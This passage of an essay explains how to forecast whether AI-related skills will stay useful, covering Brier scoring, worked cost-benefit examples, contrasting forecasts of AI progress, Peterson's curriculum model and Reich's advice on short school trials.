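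Past cases give a forecaster a starting range for how long a skill will stay useful. Job posts for Flash fell by more than 80% in five years, while touch-typing has stayed useful for more than a century. A forecaster can ask which of the two a new skill resembles more.

It is harder to know how far to adjust for AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts, about long-term risks, including AI. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored their answers to 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate overall. But both groups underestimated how well language models would do on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and superforecasters did so by more, according to the institute's *What did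 forecasters get right and wrong*.

In 2025, experts again underestimated how fast AI would improve. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. AI solved one in 2026. If the yearly chance stayed the same, 60% over fifteen years would mean only about a 6% chance in the first year. Events with a 6% chance do happen, but together with the 2022 results, this is a good reason to expect AI to improve faster than past trends suggest.

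Employment may change more slowly than the technology. One forecaster on Metaculus, a website where people publish and compare forecasts, expected little effect on jobs in the short run because firms are slow to adopt AI, but was extremely uncertain about the next five to ten years. Metaculus' *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* reported that the site's forecasters expected total American employment to fall by about 3% by 2035, while the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected growth of about 3%. The forecasters expected the occupations most exposed to AI to shrink by 17.2% and the least exposed to grow by 4.6%. These figures are a reasonable starting point for forecasting demand for an occupation's skills, but half of the questions have only 27 active forecasters or fewer, according to Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*.

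### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, defines for a single forecast as:

score = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster's overall score is the average of the scores on each forecast. The best possible score is 0 and the worst is 1, and someone who says 50% every time gets 0.25.

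Suppose two teachers in 1983 each forecast whether typing and BASIC commands would still be useful to most office workers in 2000. One was cautious about BASIC, and the other was enthusiastic about every subject on the timetable.

| Forecaster | Typing (still useful) | BASIC commands (not useful) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious teacher | 80%, scores 0.04 | 30%, scores 0.09 | 0.065 |
| Enthusiastic teacher | 90%, scores 0.01 | 90%, scores 0.81 | 0.41 |
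| Anyone saying 50% | scores 0.25 | scores 0.25 | 0.25 |

The enthusiast did slightly better on typing, but one confident mistake made her overall score worse than a coin-tosser's.

Forecasters also get their best expected Brier score by giving the probability they believe. Someone who thinks an event is 70% likely and says so can expect a score of 0.21 (0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49), where lower is better. She can expect 0.30 if she claims the event is certain and 0.25 if she hedges at 50%. A consultant selling AI courses has an incentive to exaggerate, and agreeing in advance to be scored this way would penalize exaggeration.

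Scores are comparable only between people who answered the same questions, because some questions are easier than others. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that superforecasters averaged 0.081 on ForecastBench, a standard set of forecasting questions, as of October 2025. A school that scored 0.15 on its own forecasts about skills would not necessarily be worse at forecasting. It helps to make many small forecasts, because a handful can't show whether a score came from judgement or luck.

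### Four skills, from narrow to broad

Suppose an accounting firm wants to know which AI skill to teach its junior staff. It randomly assigns 600 of them to three groups of 200. One group gets 40 hours of lessons in early 2027, another in early 2028, and the third only after a test in early 2030. In the test, everyone does the same client work with whatever AI tools the firm is using at the time, and the markers don't know who was in which group.

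The skill still helps in 2030 if the 2027 group beats the untaught group by at least 0.20 standard deviations, which Kraft would call a large effect. A one-year head start still gives an advantage if the 2027 group beats the 2028 group by at least that much. With groups of this size, chance alone would produce a lead that large about 2% of the time. The firm would have to repeat the exercise for each skill.

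The probabilities below are illustrative. They are judgements based on the evidence from computers and early AI use, and nobody has measured them.

| Skill taught for 40 hours | Chance that it still helps in 2030 | Chance that a one-year head start still shows |
|---|---|---|
| Operating one current agent tool | 10% | 3% |
| Checking AI output | 45% | 7% |
| Subject knowledge, here tax and accounting | 60% | 8% |
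| Directing several agents at once | 35% | 7% |

The closest precedent for learning to operate an agent tool is the XO laptop in Peru, where perhaps two fifths of pupils' skill with it carried over to an ordinary computer. AI tools change faster than laptops did. No model has stayed programmers' usual choice for much more than six months since mid-2024, so the accountants will almost certainly be using a different tool by 2030. The untaught group will also have learned a good deal by then from three years of working with agents.

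Checking AI output is similar to judging web pages, a skill that six hours of good lessons improved, though nobody knows how long the improvement lasts. The value of checking AI is harder to forecast because models' mistakes become rarer and harder to notice as the models improve, and firms can have one AI system check another's work. How long lessons stay useful also depends on what they teach. Tracing every figure in a report back to an invoice or bank statement should still work in 2030, while a list of mistakes that chatbots made in 2026 probably won't help.

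Subject knowledge gets the highest probability because it changes more slowly than AI tools and, as Reich argues, helps people judge what AI produces. The probability is 60% instead of 85% because junior accountants already have years of training, so another 40 hours adds little, and because by 2030 AI may answer questions about the tax rules better than anyone in the firm.

Directing several agents is the hardest skill to forecast, because it has no close precedent in software. It looks most like management, since someone has to divide up the work, give clear instructions and notice when two results conflict. Managers' skills tend to last, but AI is also learning to do this work. Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work as of August, up from under 1% in February (cited in Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for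 AI development*). If accounting goes the same way, staff will instruct one agent and it will manage the others.

The chances that a head start will still show at the test are much lower for every skill, because by then the 2028 group will have had the same lessons and two years of practice. To produce a lead of 0.20, the extra year would have to help as much as an unusually successful school programme. On these numbers, a skill can be well worth teaching even though learning it a year early gives hardly any lasting advantage.

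In 2030 the firm would score its forecasts. Suppose the lessons in subject knowledge and directing agents had helped and the other two had not. The scores would be 0.16 for subject knowledge, 0.42 for directing agents, 0.20 for checking and 0.01 for operating the tool, an average of about 0.20. That is only a little better than forecasting 50% every time, so the firm should not trust its judgement much in the next round.

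### Learning now or in a year

A forecast helps only if it changes a decision. Suppose an office worker could learn an AI tool in 60 hours now, or in 20 hours a year from now, when the tool will be easier and the teaching better. If she learns it now, there is a 50% chance that what she knows will still work in a year. If it doesn't, she will need the 20 hours of learning anyway. The tool would save her B hours in the first year.

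Compared with waiting, starting now gains her B hours and costs her 60. It also gives her a 50% chance of avoiding the 20 hours she would otherwise spend next year, which is worth 10 hours on average:

value of starting now = B − 60 + 0.5 × 20

If the tool saves her 100 hours in the first year, she gains 50 hours by starting now. If it saves her 25, she loses 25 hours by starting now. She breaks even if it saves her 50 hours, or about one hour per working week.

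The head start is worth only 10 of those hours, and would be worth only 20 if the skill were certain to survive. So what she can do with the tool this year matters far more than getting ahead of colleagues who start next year. The exceptions are people whose prospects depend on this year, such as a graduate with interviews this spring.

She may not know B in advance. Suppose it is equally likely to be 100 or 25 hours. If she commits to learning the tool without trying it first, she gains 12.5 hours on average. If she first spends five hours trying it on her real work, and continues only if she finds it will save her 100 hours, she gains 20 hours on average, even if the trial teaches her nothing she can use later.

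For a pupil, B could be below zero, because hours saved on schoolwork are often hours of practice lost.

### Two forecasts of AI progress

How likely a skill is to still be useful in a year depends on how fast AI improves, and informed people disagree widely about that. Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, said on 13 November 2026 that he had changed his mind. Earlier that year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He had seen AI go from struggling with school mathematics to solving a Millennium Prize problem in about two years, and he thought AI research had many similarly well-defined problems.

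Two weeks later, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) interviewed Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Erdil put the chance that AI would become more competent than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%, while Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040, and he doubted that better AI could keep speeding up AI research for long if the supply of computing power and real-world data stayed fixed. But he still expected AI to be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam in 2027 and to fold laundry with robots at roughly human speed, so even under his slower forecast, today's tools will change.

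The office worker's calculation shows where the disagreement matters. Suppose that if change is slow, her skill has an 80% chance of surviving and would still take 40 hours to learn next year, and that if change is fast, the chance is 20% and learning it next year would take only 5 hours. These figures are also invented. The table gives the value of starting now, in hours.

| Hours saved in the first year | Slow change | Middle case | Fast change |
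|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | −3 | −25 | −34 |
| 50 | +22 | 0 | −9 |
| 100 | +72 | +50 | +41 |

The choice of forecast matters only for someone who would save between 28 and 59 hours. Someone who would save 100 hours should start now whichever forecast she believes, and someone who would save 25 should wait. Faster progress makes a head start worth less, but it may also make the tool save more time, which is a reason to use it now.

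AI progress affects the longer forecasts more. The 60% forecast for subject knowledge uses Erdil's 20% chance that AI passes every human expert before 2029. It assumes the tax lessons have a 20% chance of still helping in 2030 if that happens and a 70% chance if it doesn't, which gives 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7, or 60%. With Kokotajlo's figure of at least 50%, the forecast falls to 45% or less. A forecaster who can't decide between the two can give a number in the middle, but should say which view of AI it depends on.

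For a child, the forecast dates matter most. An eleven-year-old who finishes a degree at 22 will start work in about 2037. On Patel's forecast, AI will have matched the best human experts seven years before that. On Erdil's median forecast, full automation will come three years after she starts. Either way, she would have few years to earn more from a skill she learned at eleven. She may still have a long career, since the Metaculus forecasters expect most people to have jobs in 2035. But if AI does transform everything soon, as a parent urging an early start may believe, the child will have little time to benefit from that start.

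These forecasts can also change within weeks. Patel revised his own over three months, and *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collected revisions by several other people in November, along with the views of many sceptics. A decision that depends on AI progress needs reviewing at least once a year.

### Teaching what AI makes easy to teach

Schools that choose what to teach by today's wages are implicitly forecasting that wages won't change. Peterson (2025), in *Training for Obsolescence*, built a mathematical model of where this could lead. In the model, a school divides pupils' time between a routine skill, such as basic coding, and a skill like negotiation. AI makes the routine skill easier to teach, but it also does the same work in offices, so the wage for that skill falls.

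Peterson compares a naive planner, who values both skills at the wages employers paid before AI spread, with an informed planner, who foresees the wages pupils will earn. As AI spreads, the naive planner gives more time to the routine skill, because each hour of teaching produces more of it, while the informed planner gives it less. Peterson measures the mismatch as the difference between the hours the two planners give the routine skill, divided by total hours, and proves that it keeps growing as AI spreads.

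As an invented example, suppose pupils split 100 hours between two skills. Each skill grows with the square root of the hours spent on it, and both pay the same at first, so both planners start with 50 hours on each. AI then makes lessons in the routine skill 1.5 times as productive and halves the wage for that skill. The naive planner raises the routine skill to 69 hours and the informed planner cuts it to 36, a mismatch of 0.33. The naive planner's pupils then earn about 6% less than the informed planner's.

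The result depends on how far the wage falls. If it fell by only a fifth, the informed planner would also give the routine skill more time, 59 hours. Peterson excludes this case by assuming that the loss in wages outweighs the gain in teaching. The model shows what would happen if AI devalued the skills it teaches best, but there is little evidence that it does. In a pilot survey, 20 educators rated how much AI would help to teach various skills, and a language model ranked the same skills by how easily AI could replace them at work over the next five to ten years. The two rankings agreed for roughly 69% of pairs of skills, compared with 50% expected by chance. Both rankings were opinions about the future, and Peterson calls the evidence suggestive.

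Forecasting wages is also much harder than it is in the model, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics found with graduates' pay. In the example, suppose the planner expects the routine skill's wage to halve and cuts its teaching time to 36 hours, but the wage holds. Her pupils earn about 6% less than they could have, the same percentage loss as in the naive school. If she had given each outcome a 50% chance, she would have spent about 56 hours on the routine skill, and her pupils would have lost only 1% to 2% either way. This is a good reason to forecast with a probability instead of a yes or no.

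Peterson adds a version of the model in which employers pay for levels of a skill. Experts earn the most, and people in the middle earn no more than people with basic knowledge because AI does their work. A school that knew this would aim for either the basics or expertise. Coding may be heading this way, since firms have cut hiring of beginners but still want senior developers. However, pupils must pass through the middle to become experts, and one who sets out for expertise at twelve and stops at eighteen is left in the middle. In the model, pupils who had no lessons in the skill also earn the basic wage, so schools can't use it to decide how much basic teaching to provide.

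The model also includes qualities such as persistence, which pupils build by struggling with hard work and which exams don't measure. A school that judges AI by test scores would buy too much of it, because it would count the higher scores but not the qualities pupils fail to build when they struggle less. Peterson recommends that governments publish several scenarios for future wages, with their uncertainty, but not use them in targets for judging schools. He also wants curriculum rules to be reviewed when the pay for a skill changes.

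### Small trials with a date on them

Reich's advice suits a school that has to act before it can forecast well. In his preface to *A Guide to AI in Schools* (Smith, Dukes and colleagues, 2025), which draws on more than 90 interviews with teachers, administrators and pupils, he suggests that teachers try an approach and tell the class it is just for this unit or semester. He also suggests that school leaders write a "2025-2026 AI policy", ask pupils, parents and teachers what they think of it, and expect to change it within a year, or within a marking period if it goes badly.

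Introducing a technology as an experiment makes a mistake easier to undo. Reich told Edutopia's Boryga that schools would probably have found it easier to ban smartphones later if they had introduced them that way. An experiment can also have different rules for different subjects. Reich describes Eric Timmons, a teacher in Santa Ana, California, who encourages pupils in his elective filmmaking classes to use AI for everything from scripts to technical problems, since they love making films and don't want to hand the work over. Reich would not recommend this for ninth-grade English, where pupils first learn to write at secondary level.

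To find out whether a trial worked, Reich tells teachers to collect work from before AI, such as lab reports from about 2022, and compare it with new reports on the outcomes they care about. This takes little time or money. But the pupils of 2022 had just been through the pandemic, and chatbots may now write part of the reports that pupils do at home, so better reports don't necessarily mean that pupils' skills have improved. Teachers can reduce these problems by mixing the old and new reports, removing names and dates before marking, and including some work that pupils did in class without AI. The classwork matters because AI can improve what pupils hand in while they learn less, as in the Turkish trial.

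One class is also too small to show much. With 30 reports in each pile, the confidence interval for the difference would be about one standard deviation wide, so even a large gain could go unnoticed. Ten classes using the same assignment and marking scheme would narrow the interval to about 0.32 standard deviations. A group of schools could improve the comparison further by randomly choosing which classes start in autumn and which in spring, because both groups would then come from the same year.

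### If the evidence takes a decade

One objection to careful testing is that it takes too long. Reich began teaching pupils to search the web in 2003, and by his account the first peer-reviewed article to demonstrate an effective way to teach this appeared in 2019. He expects good evidence about AI lessons to take a decade or more, and by then today's eleven-year-olds will have left school. Smith and colleagues say that a newer version has usually replaced an AI tool by the time researchers publish a study of it.

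Reich replies that schools can learn from their own pupils much sooner than from published research. A teacher can compare two piles of lab reports at the end of term and change the next assignment. The same history is also a reason not to rush. A school that had tested its pupils on a few real and fake websites in 2005 might have noticed that its lessons in judging them did not work.

This reply works for questions about teaching, such as whether feedback from a chatbot improves a lab report. It doesn't work for the question of whether an advantage lasts, because a comparison at the end of term can't show what pupils will earn at thirty. Schools have to rely on forecasts for that, and their best protection is to teach things that would be worth learning even if the forecast were wrong. Subject knowledge meets that test better than knowing how to use this year's AI agent.

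Schools can still practise forecasting on questions that resolve quickly. Before a trial starts in January, a science department could write down a 60% chance that its June lab reports will be better reasoned than those from 2022. The forecast's squared error would be 0.16 if they are and 0.36 if they aren't. After twenty such forecasts, the department would have some idea of how far to trust its judgement about AI.
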